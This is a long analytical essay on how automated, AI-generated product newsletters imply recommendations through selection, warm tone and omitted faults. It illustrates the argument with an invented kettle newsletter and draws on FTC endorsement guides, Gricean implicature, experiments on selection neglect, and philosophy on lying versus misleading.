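# Implied endorsement in automated content: when selection and tone amount to a recommendation

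## What implied endorsement is and how an automated feed produces it

An implied endorsement is a recommendation that readers reasonably infer from what a publisher puts out and how the publisher words it, though no sentence states it. The idea is older than automated publishing, and advertising regulators have used it for years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, treats a promotional message as an endorsement if consumers are likely to believe that it reflects the opinions, findings or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) gives the example of a television advertisement for golf balls that shows a famous golfer practising drives, which counts as an endorsement even though the golfer never speaks.

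Those guides apply to advertising, marketing and promotion, but the inference behind them is more general and now arises in publications that no person edits item by item. By January 2025, Good Daily, a network of AI-generated local newsletters, had spread to 355 US towns and cities (Deck, 2025). The newsletter company 6AM City has since bought it. In *What 10 Years in Local Media Taught Us About Scaling*, 6AM City's founders, Johnston and Heafy, describe an editorial line of "positive and relevant news and events", in contrast to sensationalism, crime and politics. They plan to bring the acquired newsletters under the company's standards gradually. According to News Machines, leaving out controversy widens the possible audience and appeals to advertisers. Letter Operators, a trade newsletter, put the running cost in 2026 at less than a dollar a day per town, with no editorial staff. Most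 of the content is community news, and the company is open about its preference for the positive. But 6AM City also has a section for products, where a reader who misjudges a product loses money.

### An invented newsletter

Suppose a newsletter called *New for the Home* uses software to gather makers' announcements, shop pages, customer reviews and the occasional press article about roughly 200 new household products each month. A language model rates each product's texts as favourable or not. If they are favourable, a second step turns them into a short item; otherwise, the product is dropped. This test is the newsletter's selection rule. A selection rule decides which candidate items a publisher runs, and it can be written down or built into software. In a typical month, 60 of the 200 products get through, a pass rate of 30 per cent. Nobody at the newsletter has handled any of the 200,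 and the words "we recommend" never appear.

Here is one item in full:

> The new Orrin kettle is built for quiet mornings. Its maker rates it at 58 decibels, about as loud as conversation, and five temperature settings cover everything from green tea to coffee. Buyers praise the slim spout and its thin, steady stream. The 1.2-litre steel body comes in four colours, with a reassuring two-year guarantee. It is in shops now at $49.

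Every statement in the item is true. Orrin designed the kettle to be quiet and publishes the 58-decibel figure, and buyers praised the spout. The source texts also included a manual that says a full kettle takes seven minutes to boil, and complaints from nine of 70 buyers that the lid sticks. The item omits both facts only because the instructions asked for 60 lively words. A reader may well think that somebody tried this kettle, found it quiet and judged it worth $49.

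### Selection, tone and silence

That belief can form in three ways. It helps to distinguish them, because an operator who prevents one does not prevent the other two.

Selection comes first, because it works before anyone writes a word. The Orrin kettle is in the newsletter and 140 other products are not, and this would still be so if the item gave only a name, a capacity and a price. The FTC's guides isolate the effect neatly. A dog owner with no tie to the manufacturer praises a dog food on an independent review site, and the review is not an endorsement. If the owner submits it to the manufacturer's own site and the manufacturer chooses to highlight it on the homepage, it becomes one. The review is the same; the manufacturer's choice has made the difference. (Choosing can also work by subtraction, as when the clothing retailer Fashion Nova held back its less favourable customer reviews.)

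Tone is how favourable or unfavourable a text sounds, apart from the facts it states. In the Orrin item, the favourable tone comes from "built for quiet mornings" and "reassuring". Two more FTC examples show the effect of tone. In the first, a games developer pays a student to stream a new game, and the student seems to enjoy it. The student never tells anyone to buy the game, but the guides call the apparent enjoyment "implicitly a recommendation". In the second, an actor demonstrates an exercise machine, reports who designed it and which muscles it works, and gives the price. The guides find no endorsement here, because nothing the actor says or does suggests a personal view. So even a little visible pleasure can convey an opinion that favourable facts, stated flatly, may not.

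It is less clear how much weight an unstated opinion carries. According to the Lazaridis Institute's *Does the language used in online recommendations lead to worse decisions?*, the marketing researchers Grant Packard and Jonah Berger compared explicit endorsements ("I recommend") with implicit ones ("I like") in more than 1,000 online reviews and four experiments. Readers thought that people who wrote "I recommend" had more expertise and liked the product more, and they were more willing to buy it. This suggests that a single implied endorsement is weaker than a single explicit one. The comparison is loose, though, because "I like" is clearly a person's opinion, while the kettle item has no visible speaker.

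Silence here means mentioning no faults. It can produce a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something relevant. The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a securities case. According to the opinion, available on FindLaw, a half-truth states the truth "only so far as it goes" and leaves out a critical qualification, while a pure omission is saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. SCOTUSblog highlights the Court's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing about it to his parents is a pure omission, and telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. "Buyers praise the slim spout" is also a half-truth, because some of the same buyers could not get the lid open. The newsletter's silence about the 140 rejected products is harder to classify, since it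 prints nothing about them that could be half true. Whether that silence misleads depends on whether readers have reason to expect those products to be mentioned.

### How readers work out what nobody wrote

Implied endorsement works through what Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it and hearers work out by assuming the speaker is being cooperative. In Grice's account, cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires, do not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, stay relevant, and are clear. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, hearers look for something the speaker might have meant that would make sense of it.

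Grice's example of a reference letter shows how this works. A teacher writes about a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and makes only two remarks, both pleasant and accurate: the pupil's English is excellent, and he has attended tutorials regularly. These remarks sink the application because of what the reader can infer from them. The teacher is willing to help, since he wrote the letter. He knows the pupil's work, and he knows that the reader wants to hear about philosophy. So there must be something he wants to convey but is reluctant to write down, and that only makes sense if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

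Readers interpret an omission by considering what a well-informed and helpful writer would have included. They expect the teacher's letter about a philosopher to praise his philosophy, so they take the lack of praise as a criticism. By the same reasoning, they expect the newsletter to mention any problem with the new kettle's lid, so they take the lack of a warning as a recommendation.

Selection and tone both fit the same account. Grice imagines a driver who has run out of petrol and hears from a passer-by that there is a garage round the corner. The driver assumes that the garage is, or at least may be, open and selling petrol, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Subscribers to a newsletter about household goods can likewise assume that a kettle featured in it is worth their attention. If the newsletter describes the kettle warmly, they also suppose, following the maxim about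 evidence, that the writer had grounds for doing so.

All of this reasoning needs a writer who knows the product and would mention its faults. *New for the Home* has no such writer. Nobody there has used the kettle, and the software drops products with bad reports before the writing starts. The result is a case that Grice allows for, in which what a speaker says is true but what he implicates is false. Readers also lack the cue that the letter gives, because the teacher withholds information blatantly and expects his reader to notice. Grice contrasts this with a speaker who breaks a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" and is, in some cases, liable to mislead. Subscribers have never seen the nine complaints, so they cannot notice that the feed leaves them out.

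Subscribers would conclude less if they knew that nobody tests anything the newsletter covers. They would take "no fault mentioned" to mean only "no fault known to us". In another of Grice's examples, a friend planning a trip asks where a third person lives, and the speaker answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The friend gathers that the speaker does not know the town. Grice held that a speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a clause that disowns it, which is the theory behind notices that begin "We have not tested". Whether hurried readers take in such a notice is an empirical question.

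Grice was describing speakers with intentions. In his general pattern, the speaker intends the hearer to reach the unstated conclusion, or is at least willing to let him. It is doubtful that a language model condensing product pages does either, and the person who wrote the selection rule may never have considered what it would convey. Strictly, then, some of what readers take from a feed may be mistaken inference rather than implicature. The distinction hardly matters to readers, who can be misled either way. Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, notes that someone who says only true things can unwittingly lead a hearer to a false belief, whereas lying has to be deliberate. She also explains that misleading is easy to defend because the speaker can point out that the statement was true and that the hearer supplied the rest. An operator who protests "we never said we tested it" is therefore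 right about the text but has not addressed what readers reasonably took from it. For this reason, the definition of implied endorsement starts with the readers and leaves out the publisher's intentions.

### Declared guides and feeds that look neutral

Many publications print only what they like without misleading anyone. A Google profile describes what Nice News offers as "News, but only the good stuff", and four curators help its team find stories across more than 100 outlets. Its subscribers do not conclude that nothing bad happened that day. A product guide that calls itself "the 60 best" doesn't mislead its readers either. It is a declared guide, so they know that inclusion means approval.

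A declared guide may still have no basis for its approval. Boing Boing (2024) discussed an accusation by Housefresh, a site that tests air purifiers, that major publishers' "best of" lists claimed hands-on testing that had never happened. Boing Boing called the evidence "circumstantial but overwhelming". If the accusation is right, those lists, unlike the Orrin item, contained false statements that a fact-checker could in principle find.

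*New for the Home* includes no statement of how its items are selected. Its title suggests news, or perhaps a listing of whatever came out that month, and readers will differ in how they take it. Those who see it as somebody's picks will infer that the Orrin was chosen over other kettles. Those who see it as a full listing will infer no recommendation from inclusion, as with a telephone directory, but they will wrongly assume that nothing has been left out. Reboul gives the case of a person who asks who came to Mary's birthday, hears "John and Paul", and gathers that none of the other likely guests did. Similarly, a newsletter with this title appears to answer the question of what is new for the home, so sixty cheerful items a month suggest that these are the new products and that new products are mostly good. Readers who conclude this have mistaken a positive-only feed, which leaves out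 everything unfavourable, for the whole market.

So the same 60 items can be harmless under one title and misleading under another. This is encouraging for operators, since a title is easier to change than a selection rule.

### What automation changes

Human editors also have favourites, write warmly and skip faults, but colleagues and changing moods can interrupt these habits. Software applies the same rule every time, to 2,400 products a year at *New for the Home* and far more across a network of several hundred editions. Real publishers present this consistency as a strength. At Forkast, an AI "editor-mind" reviews every draft and returns or declines those that score below 80 points. According to gentic.news' *Transparency & Trust*, 17 scheduled AI agents collect, filter, analyse and draft the site's content, and every article passes through the same seven stages. This is sensible for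 quality control, and Forkast's threshold measures how good the draft is, not how good the news is. But consistency also repeats any bias in the rule. A rule that treats "well reviewed" as "worth buying" would do so 200 times a month at *New for the Home*.

An editor who has turned down 140 products also remembers some of them. When she writes about the Orrin, she knows that a rejected kettle boiled in half the time, so a "though" or a "for the price" slips in. The model that writes the Orrin item receives only the Orrin texts. In some operations, no person sees the finished text either. The Daily Clearing's *Editorial Policy* discloses that AI agents generate and publish its stories without a human editor reviewing individual editions beforehand, and that several models cross-check the factual claims. That check is useful, but the Orrin item would pass it. Software could keep a far better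 record of the rejected products than any editor's memory, but somebody has to build that record and consult it.

Tone comes from both the model and the sellers. Pachal's *From 400 Cities to 2,000* describes how 6AM City takes material directly from businesses, social media and partners' data feeds. AI then "curates, packages, and personalizes" it within a voice and limits that people have set. Text from a business is usually enthusiastic. A model working from one set of instructions can then describe a kettle, a mop and a desk lamp with the same enthusiasm, and researchers have measured shifts in tone between AI summaries and their sources. Readers can learn something from a human reviewer's enthusiasm because it varies from product to product, but someone who reads a single automated item can't tell whether its enthusiasm is the same for every product and therefore uninformative.

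Finally, readers may not know whether anyone judged the content. One of the Good Daily newsletters, almost completely automated, promised readers in Bloomington, Indiana, news "curated especially for you", as Limestone Post found. Blum adds in *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated ‘local’ newsletters* that the newsletters claimed to come from the local community. Other publishers have invented reviewers. A contractor, AdVon, supplied *Sports Illustrated* with product reviews under the names of fake writers, with fictional biographies and AI-generated portraits, according to reporting quoted at downes.ca. Most feeds neither claim to be curated nor invent reviewers, so readers have to guess whether anyone judged the items.

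Some people are suspicious of AI recommendations. In a January 2026 survey of more than 1,000 US consumers, reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), 86 per cent had concerns about AI-generated product recommendations, and 21 per cent thought that somebody had paid for them. The marketing platform Omnisend commissioned the survey, which asked about AI recommendations in general, not about newsletters. However, 84 per cent of the respondents said they trust online product reviews. The Orrin item reads like a short review, quotes buyers' praise and has no byline, so a subscriber could easily treat it with either suspicion or trust.

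## What readers infer from a feed that shows only good items

A subscriber to *New for the Home* cannot see how often its selection rule lets a poor product through, or how many products it keeps out. How wrong a reader can be depends on both figures.

### Too much trust in the filter, and blindness to it

Suppose 80 of the month's 200 products are good, meaning most buyers would still be pleased with them after a year, and the other 120 are poor. The operator loosens the selection rule to make the newsletter fuller than usual. The rule now passes 90 per cent of the good products, which mostly get good reviews. It also passes 30 per cent of the poor ones, because makers describe everything warmly and early buyers may not have found the faults yet.

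| | Good | Poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Published | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| Dropped | 8 | 84 | 92 |

Of the 108 published items, 72 are good, which is 67 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer from the percentages alone:

P(good | published) = (0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

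Inclusion in the feed raises the chance that a product is good from 40 per cent to 67 per cent, so a reader is right to take it as mild encouragement.

Another reader assumes that somebody tries the products out, and she pictures a test that passes the same 90 per cent of good products but only 5 per cent of poor ones. That test would let through 72 good products and six poor ones, so she believes that 92 per cent of what she reads about is good. She expects about eight duds among the 108 items, but there are 36. She trusts the filter too much. She might notice the error if she knew the totals, since her imagined test would have passed only 78 products, not 108, but the newsletter doesn't print them.

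Another reader never thinks about a filter, so he takes the feed for the whole market and concludes that nearly everything new is well received. In fact, only 108 of the 200 products, or 54 per cent, are well received, and fewer still are good. He treats the items he sees as a fair sample and ignores those that were filtered out, an error researchers call selection neglect.

The two errors cause different harm. Trusting the feed too much leads readers to buy a particular kettle, such as the Orrin. Failing to account for the bad items it leaves out gives them a rosy view of kettles, mops and lamps in general, and may make them less careful with their next purchase, wherever they read about it. The same person can make both errors.

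The trusting reader and the reader who sees no filter are also affected differently when the operator changes the rule. In this example the odds that a product is good start at 2 to 3. Publication multiplies them by the ratio of the two pass rates, 90 to 30, which raises them to 2 to 1. Only that ratio matters. In a more typical month, when only 60 products get through, the rule might pass half of the good products (40) and a sixth of the poor ones (20). The ratio is still 3, so 67 per cent of the published items would still be good, and the trusting reader would be no better off. The reader who sees no filter would be more mistaken than before, because he still reads nothing but praise when only 30 per cent of products were well received. Publishing less makes a feed more reliable only if the cuts fall mainly on poor products.

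### "If it had a serious fault, I would have heard"

Readers also draw conclusions from what an item leaves out. A person may conclude that something has not happened because a source that would have reported it has not done so. This is usually called coverage-supported inference, and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined it in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

Often this is perfectly sensible. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, gives the case of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because the *New York Times* would have told her by now. Everything rests on that "would have". As Bayruns García sets out Goldberg's account, five conditions have to hold before such a belief is reliable enough to count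 as knowledge:

- some source is disposed to report on matters of this kind;
- that source reliably uncovers and publishes them;
- enough time has passed for it to do so;
- the person has come across no such report;
- the person would have come across a report if there had been one.

A subscriber who opens every issue of *New for the Home* and has read nothing about the Orrin's sticking lid meets the last two conditions, but the newsletter fails the others. Nobody there is inclined to report faults, and the software left out the complaints it had about the lid. Timing is also a problem, because a seal that perishes after a year cannot feature in reviews from the month of launch. Goldberg made the same point about news in an interview with Iran Daily (2023), saying that nobody can expect the *New York Times* to know what happened in Chicago 15 minutes ago.

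Bayes' rule shows how large the subscriber's mistake is. A third of the 108 published products are poor. If the newsletter had testers who reported a serious fault in nine out of ten poor products, only about 5 per cent of the products without a reported fault would be poor, and the lack of a reported fault would be strong evidence of quality. But *New for the Home* never mentions a fault in any product, good or poor, so a reader can't learn anything about quality from the lack of criticism, and the chance that a product is poor stays at one in three.

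The subscriber's mistake is understandable. On Goldberg's account, a person can be justified in a belief of this kind even when it is false, provided that she has a sound sense of how news reaches her and the process usually works. Someone who grew up with consumer magazines that tested what they wrote about may well have formed her expectations reasonably, but she has carried them over to a publisher that works differently. Goldberg (2022), in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes something similar in local news, where many people still expect a level of coverage that the remaining outlets no longer provide.

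The mistake can also make people reject true information. Goldberg tells of a well-informed friend who flatly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. In a much graver example from Bayruns García, a white worker in 1980s Detroit dismisses a colleague's true account of how the police treat Black drivers, because his newspaper has not reported it. A subscriber may reason the same way about a kettle, though far less is at stake. When a neighbour complains about the Orrin's lid, the subscriber may put it down to bad luck, assuming the newsletter would have mentioned a real defect. Goldberg warns that faulty expectations of coverage leave people highly confident in badly mistaken beliefs.

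### Why silence ought to be bad news

According to economic theory, readers should treat silence as a warning. Economists call this argument unraveling, and it goes back to papers by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981.

In a simple example, each seller's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. Sellers can prove their number at no cost or keep quiet, but they cannot lie. If everybody kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would be undervalued, so they speak up. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and they assume the new average, 2. That gives sellers with a 3 a reason to speak. The average then falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 speak as well. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers correctly assume that any silent seller has a 1.

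A reader who understood the argument would notice that the Orrin item mentions the colours but not the boiling time. A quick boil is an obvious thing to boast about, so she would suspect a slow one, and she would be right. But she could not be sure. The theory assumes that a writer gives up nothing by disclosing a fact, but in a 60-word item each fact takes space from another, so one may be missing because it is bad or because it did not fit.

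Omitting a whole product is far more revealing, since 84 of the 92 products that the rule dropped (91 per cent) are poor. Anyone who knew that the newsletter had examined a mop and left it out would have good reason to avoid it. But subscribers don't know which products it examined, so they can't tell a rejected mop from one that the software never came across.

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) test whether people reason this way when the conditions are right. They first describe markets where disclosure falls short of what the theory predicts. Many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. Because this could have several causes, such as cost, they recreated the sellers' game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School with 324 participants.

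In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and drew a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender saw the number and chose to report it truthfully or skip. If the sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank space and knew the sender had chosen to leave it blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

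Without feedback, senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s about 80% of the time, but 2s only a little over 40% of the time and 1s about 10% of the time. Receivers became wary of blanks, but still guessed too high. When participants kept the same role throughout, the number behind a blank averaged 1.73 and receivers guessed 2.24. When participants switched roles, the figures were 1.80 and 2.28, so even people who had hidden low numbers themselves overestimated the numbers that others hid. A sender with a 2 therefore lost nothing by leaving it out. Multiplying the stakes by ten in an extra round did not noticeably reduce the receivers' losses.

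Not every receiver made this mistake. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, and most of the estimates were near one extreme or the other. In the 2021 journal version, they write that "many" receivers are insufficiently sceptical.

Feedback after every round almost eliminated the error. Some participants were told after each round what the secret number had been and how much they had earned, and over the last 15 rounds their average guess after a blank was 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. There was no such improvement without feedback. In the fixed-role group, the average guess over the last 15 rounds was 2.18, against a true average of 1.59. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues also showed some participants how often senders had reported and withheld each number. Guesses in the next five rounds did not improve, even though participants now had exactly the information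 needed to work out what a blank means.

A newsletter gives its readers almost none of the feedback that worked. Jin and colleagues point out that a buyer discovers a cereal's crunch at once, and again with every packet, but may never discover the fat content of a salad dressing. Someone who buys an Orrin kettle will find out about the lid within a week. But most people buy a kettle only once every several years, and nobody writes to subscribers about the products the newsletter dropped.

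### When the missing items leave no gap

The blank space in that experiment was visible, but a feed leaves no gap where it omits an item, so the reader sees only a continuous list of positive ones. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied a situation much closer to that of a feed reader.

Enke paid participants at the University of Bonn for accurately estimating the average of six values, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised information source then showed some of the other five. After a guess of "above", it showed all of those above 100, adding low values only when necessary to reach a minimum of three. After a guess of "below", it favoured low values in the same way. The participant then estimated the average.

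None of this was secret. The instructions explained how the source worked, and nobody could begin without correctly answering questions about it.

Suppose that a participant has guessed "above" and has now seen 130, 110, 130 and 150. The average of these four is 130. But there were six values, and the source would have shown the other two if they had been high. They must be 50, 70 or 90, and 70 is the best estimate for each. The correct answer is therefore

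(130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 660 / 6 = 110

The calculation is easy for anyone who remembers that two values are missing. In one of Enke's eight tasks, the screen showed 150, 110, 150 and 110. Those four values average 130, but counting each missing value as 70 brings the average down to 110. A control group saw the same four values plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and their average estimate was 109.8. Participants who had to remember the missing values for themselves gave 119.4 on average.

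Enke found that about 60 per cent of participants were best described by either exact correction for the missing values or full neglect, which means averaging the values on the screen and ignoring the rest. Only about half of the participants used one method consistently, but 87 per cent of those who did were at one of these two extremes. The others switched between methods from task to task and leaned towards neglect. So most participants did not make the partial correction that one might infer from the 119.4. A publisher who assumes that the average reader discounts the feed a little may be wrong, because some readers may discount it fully and others not at all.

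Enke's further experiments suggest that many of the neglectful participants could have made the correction but never thought of it. Almost 80 per cent of participants could give the correct average of a set of low or high values when asked directly. When Enke hid values at random, so that there was no slant to correct, people still averaged the values they could see and ignored what they already knew about the rest.

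Complexity increased the neglect of missing values. In one version every high value was 130, and in another the high values were awkward numbers such as 104, 114 and 148. Any missing value was a 70 in both, so the correction was equally easy. Yet participants with the awkward numbers neglected the missing values considerably more, although they also spent longer on the task. Enke attributes this to the arithmetic, which left them less attention for what was absent. Cutting the number of draws from six to two also reduced neglect. If the same holds for reading, people reading a page full of decibels, litres and colours are less likely to remember the products that aren't on it.

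The most encouraging result came from a short hint that Enke added to the instructions and the decision screen, telling participants to pay attention also to the values the source had not shown them. On a scale where 0 is full correction and 1 is full neglect, the median fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. Enke estimates that the hint removed about half of the neglect. Participants already knew how the source worked, so the hint gave them no new information, but it reminded them of the missing values when they mattered. This is relevant to the experiments, discussed later, on telling people the selection rule.

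Feedback helped with the secret numbers but not here. Participants who first did six practice tasks, and learned the true answer after each, were just as neglectful afterwards. This may be because Jin and colleagues' receivers repeatedly learned exactly what a blank had hidden, while Enke's participants learned that their estimate was off, which could have happened for many reasons. Enke's participants also had far fewer chances to learn.

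Judging numbers on a laboratory screen is very different from judging kettles, and people may be more suspicious of a publisher than of a computer. But Enke's participants had an easier task in one respect, because they knew there were six values and could count the missing ones. A subscriber to *New for the Home* who remembers that products are missing still doesn't know whether nine or 92 were left out.

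### Better selectors, worse impressions

A more competent filter helps a reader who trusts the feed too much, because it brings the share of good products in the feed closer to what she already believes. But it can make things worse for a reader who assumes the feed represents the whole market.

*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) demonstrated this with an investment game in Berlin. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Each participant saw only one die and decided whether to pay €1 for a chance of winning €3.40, which is worth doing if the probability of success is above 29 per cent. Participants could also consult a record of past projects, but it included only those that the other members of their group had invested in.

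A project whose visible die shows a 6 has a 15 per cent chance of success, so a sensible investor declines it. If the other members each saw a different die and invested whenever it showed 6 or more, they would have taken up half of these projects, including all the successes, because any project that succeeded must have had at least a 6 on both of the other dice. In the record, these projects therefore succeed 30 per cent of the time and look worth the money.

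In an experiment by Barron and colleagues, participants knew all the rules and could have ignored the record of investments, but they relied on it heavily and invested too much. When the researchers replaced one group member with a computer that saw all three dice and backed only winners, the record improved and the remaining participants became even more overoptimistic. In a second experiment, the researchers found that an overwhelming majority of people were at least partly naive. Simplifying how the data arose reduced the problem but did not remove it.

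The bias disappeared in the condition where all the group members looked at the same die. The others' decisions then depended only on something the participant could also see, so the projects with a 6 in the record were no luckier than other projects with a 6. A newsletter could avoid the bias in the same way. If it listed every new kettle under $50, readers would see the price in each item, and the kettles would be a fair sample of cheap kettles. Readers can't allow for the selection when it depends on a rating they never see.

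### Readers that are machines

Some readers of a feed are now AI assistants, which search the web and consult outside texts while carrying out a request. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested in September 2026 whether language models can keep such texts from swaying a choice the texts should not affect.

Zheng and colleagues wrote 24 shopping tasks, each with two fictional products. The correct answer was always the cheapest product that met every requirement. In one task, the shopper needs a charger that delivers at least 65 watts. One charger delivers 65 watts for A$49 and the other delivers 60 watts for A$44, so only the more expensive one qualifies. Before each task, the model read three short customer reviews of one of the two products. The reviews praised or criticised features unrelated to the requirements, such as the packaging, the lettering on the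 labels or the tone of customer service. They checked by hand that no review changed the correct answer.

Across five open-weight models, which product the reviews named affected the choice much more than whether they praised or criticised it. Without reviews, the probability of choosing the wrong product was 9 per cent. Praise for that product raised the probability by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17.1. Overall, switching the reviews from the right product to the wrong one shifted the choice by 16.9 points, while switching from criticism to praise shifted it by only 2.2.

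The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of naming, because the models already chose the right product about 91 per cent of the time and reviews of that product could do little to raise that figure. The effect also varied widely between models. Reviews of the wrong product raised its chances of being chosen by 26 to 30 points with Mistral Small 3.2 and by less than 4 with Llama 3.3 70B. The reviews were synthetic, and each model read about one product at a time, whereas a newsletter names dozens.

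This is also not quite the same error that Enke's participants made, because the models had the full specifications of both products and did not need to infer anything about missing ones. An operator's plain wording may help human readers, but an assistant of this kind could still favour the Orrin merely because the newsletter mentions it, and products that the selection rule dropped would not get that advantage.

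Zheng and colleagues also tested three leading commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, though not on the shopping tasks. They gave the models a set of everyday organisational decisions, preceded by reports of success or failure in unrelated workplaces. All three became bolder after the success stories and more cautious after the failures, in one case by almost 50 points. The researchers also tried instructing the five public models to evaluate outside information critically. This reduced the influence of the failure stories by about 37 per cent but did not change the influence of the success stories, the only kind that a positive-only feed supplies.

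## When true, favourable and incomplete writing is deceptive, and who answers for it

A subscriber can end up with a false belief about the Orrin kettle without anyone deceiving her. She might have skimmed the item or confused the Orrin with another kettle. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and distinguishes it from lying and from withholding information. So whether *New for the Home* deceived her depends on how the belief arose and what the people behind the newsletter intended.

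Lying is narrower than deception. Philosophers usually define it as saying or asserting something one believes to be false. Marsili and Löhr repeat a standard example in *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*. A dying woman asks her doctor how her son is. The doctor saw the son in good health the day before, but knows that he has since died. The doctor lies if he answers "He's fine", but merely misleads her if he answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true.

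The Orrin item is like the doctor's second answer, but the line between the two answers isn't always clear. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn thinks that someone who asks "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", knowing that John has no car, has lied, even though they only asked a question. By the same reasoning, a headline such as "Why every buyer loves the Orrin" would be a lie if its writer knew about the complaints. Viebahn's test is whether the speaker could consistently dismiss a demand to defend the claim. Marsili and Löhr object that the test is circular, because judging whether a dismissal is consistent requires already knowing what the speaker was committed to. Even so, an operator who relies on having printed nothing false should check what the headlines presuppose.

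### Is misleading any better than lying?

Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, disagrees with the common feeling that the doctor's second answer is less bad than the first. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) sets out her argument that a moral difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. If the outcome and motive are the same, only the method is left, and Saul thinks that the choice between a false sentence and a misleading true one matters no more than a killer's choice of weapon. *Assertion, Lying, and Untruthfully Implicating* (Pepp) retells her example of a chef who wants to kill a guest with a deadly peanut allergy and cooks the dinner in peanut oil. Saul thinks it would be no better for him to tell the guest, truthfully, that he didn't put any peanuts in than to say, falsely, that the food is perfectly safe.

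The best opposing argument is that people need to be able to rely on what others assert. Seana Shiffrin holds that explicit words give people precise and authoritative access to each other's minds, and that lying corrupts this access. Jonathan Adler argues that assertion demands truthfulness in a way that hinting does not. We can fairly ask someone who asserts something how they know it, whereas a hint leaves the hearer to draw the conclusion. On this view, readers share responsibility for what they infer. Pepp cites a reading of Kant on which a person's duty is to assert only what is true, and other people are, at least in some cases, responsible for their own mistaken inferences.

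Sometimes an audience is responsible for its own deception, as Barber illustrates with a man who is convinced that all philosophers are obnoxious. An acquaintance who wants to keep him away from a party tells him, truthfully, that the host is a charming philosopher. She means him to form a false belief, but he forms it because of his own prejudice. Similarly, a subscriber who decides that the Orrin will last 20 years because it comes in four colours is solely to blame for the mistake.

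But a subscriber who takes a warm product item as a recommendation is making an ordinary, predictable inference. Hearers have to make inferences even to understand plain assertions, for instance to work out whom a name refers to, so making one can't by itself shift the responsibility to her. Pepp also points out that people do challenge hints. The dying woman could ask, "How do you know nothing terrible happened to him today?", and "I didn't say that" would not answer her. Similarly, if a subscriber asks why the newsletter recommends the Orrin, it isn't enough to reply, "We only said that buyers like the spout."

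A publisher who deliberately prompts the inference has even less of an excuse. Suppose the publisher tries two versions of an item, finds that the warmer one sells more kettles because readers think somebody has tested them, and keeps it. Readers still draw the conclusion themselves, but the publisher chose the words to make them do so. Barber compares two shoplifters, one who disables the security tags and one who drops things into his bag and, if anyone stops him, says he forgot to pay. The second is harder to catch out but acts just as wrongly.

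Clea Rees argues that misleading is worse than lying in ordinary conversation, because trusting a hint means assuming that the speaker is fully cooperative, which takes more goodwill than assuming that the speaker avoids falsehoods. Pepp replies that if hearers extend this full trust in ordinary conversation, a lie betrays it just as much. Rees makes an exception for courts, business negotiations and other settings where people expect each other to mislead within the rules. Readers likewise expect salesmanship from a maker's brochure, but not from an apparently independent newsletter, so the newsletter's readers are easier to mislead.

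Overall, Saul's argument is the stronger one when applied to publishers. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, also finds no good argument that lying is worse than deceiving by implicature, other things being equal. An operator who wants readers to believe something false does not act any better by keeping each sentence accurate.

### What the reader wanted to know

In *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*, Stokke treats a conversation as a joint attempt to find out how things are by answering smaller questions. On his view, to mislead is to steer this inquiry away from the truth, and whether a misleading remark is also a lie depends on the question it addresses. This matters because readers come to the same item with different questions.

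In one of Stokke's examples, Doris got drunk at an office party and insulted her boss, Sean. He took it lightly and they stayed friends, but she later lost her job in a round of cutbacks. Her resentful ex-husband, William, wants to stop Elizabeth from hiring her. When Elizabeth asks why Doris lost her job, he replies that she insulted Sean at a party. Stokke counts this as a lie, because in answer to that question William is saying that the insult was the reason. If Elizabeth had asked how Doris gets on with Sean, the same reply would only have misled her. William could then have taken back the suggestion that they were on bad terms by adding that they are still friends.

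Stokke represents a question as the set of possibilities it distinguishes. "Who is working?", asked about three people including Mary, gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, since each person either is or isn't working. A complete answer picks out one of the eight. "Mary is working" is a partial answer that rules out four and leaves four open.

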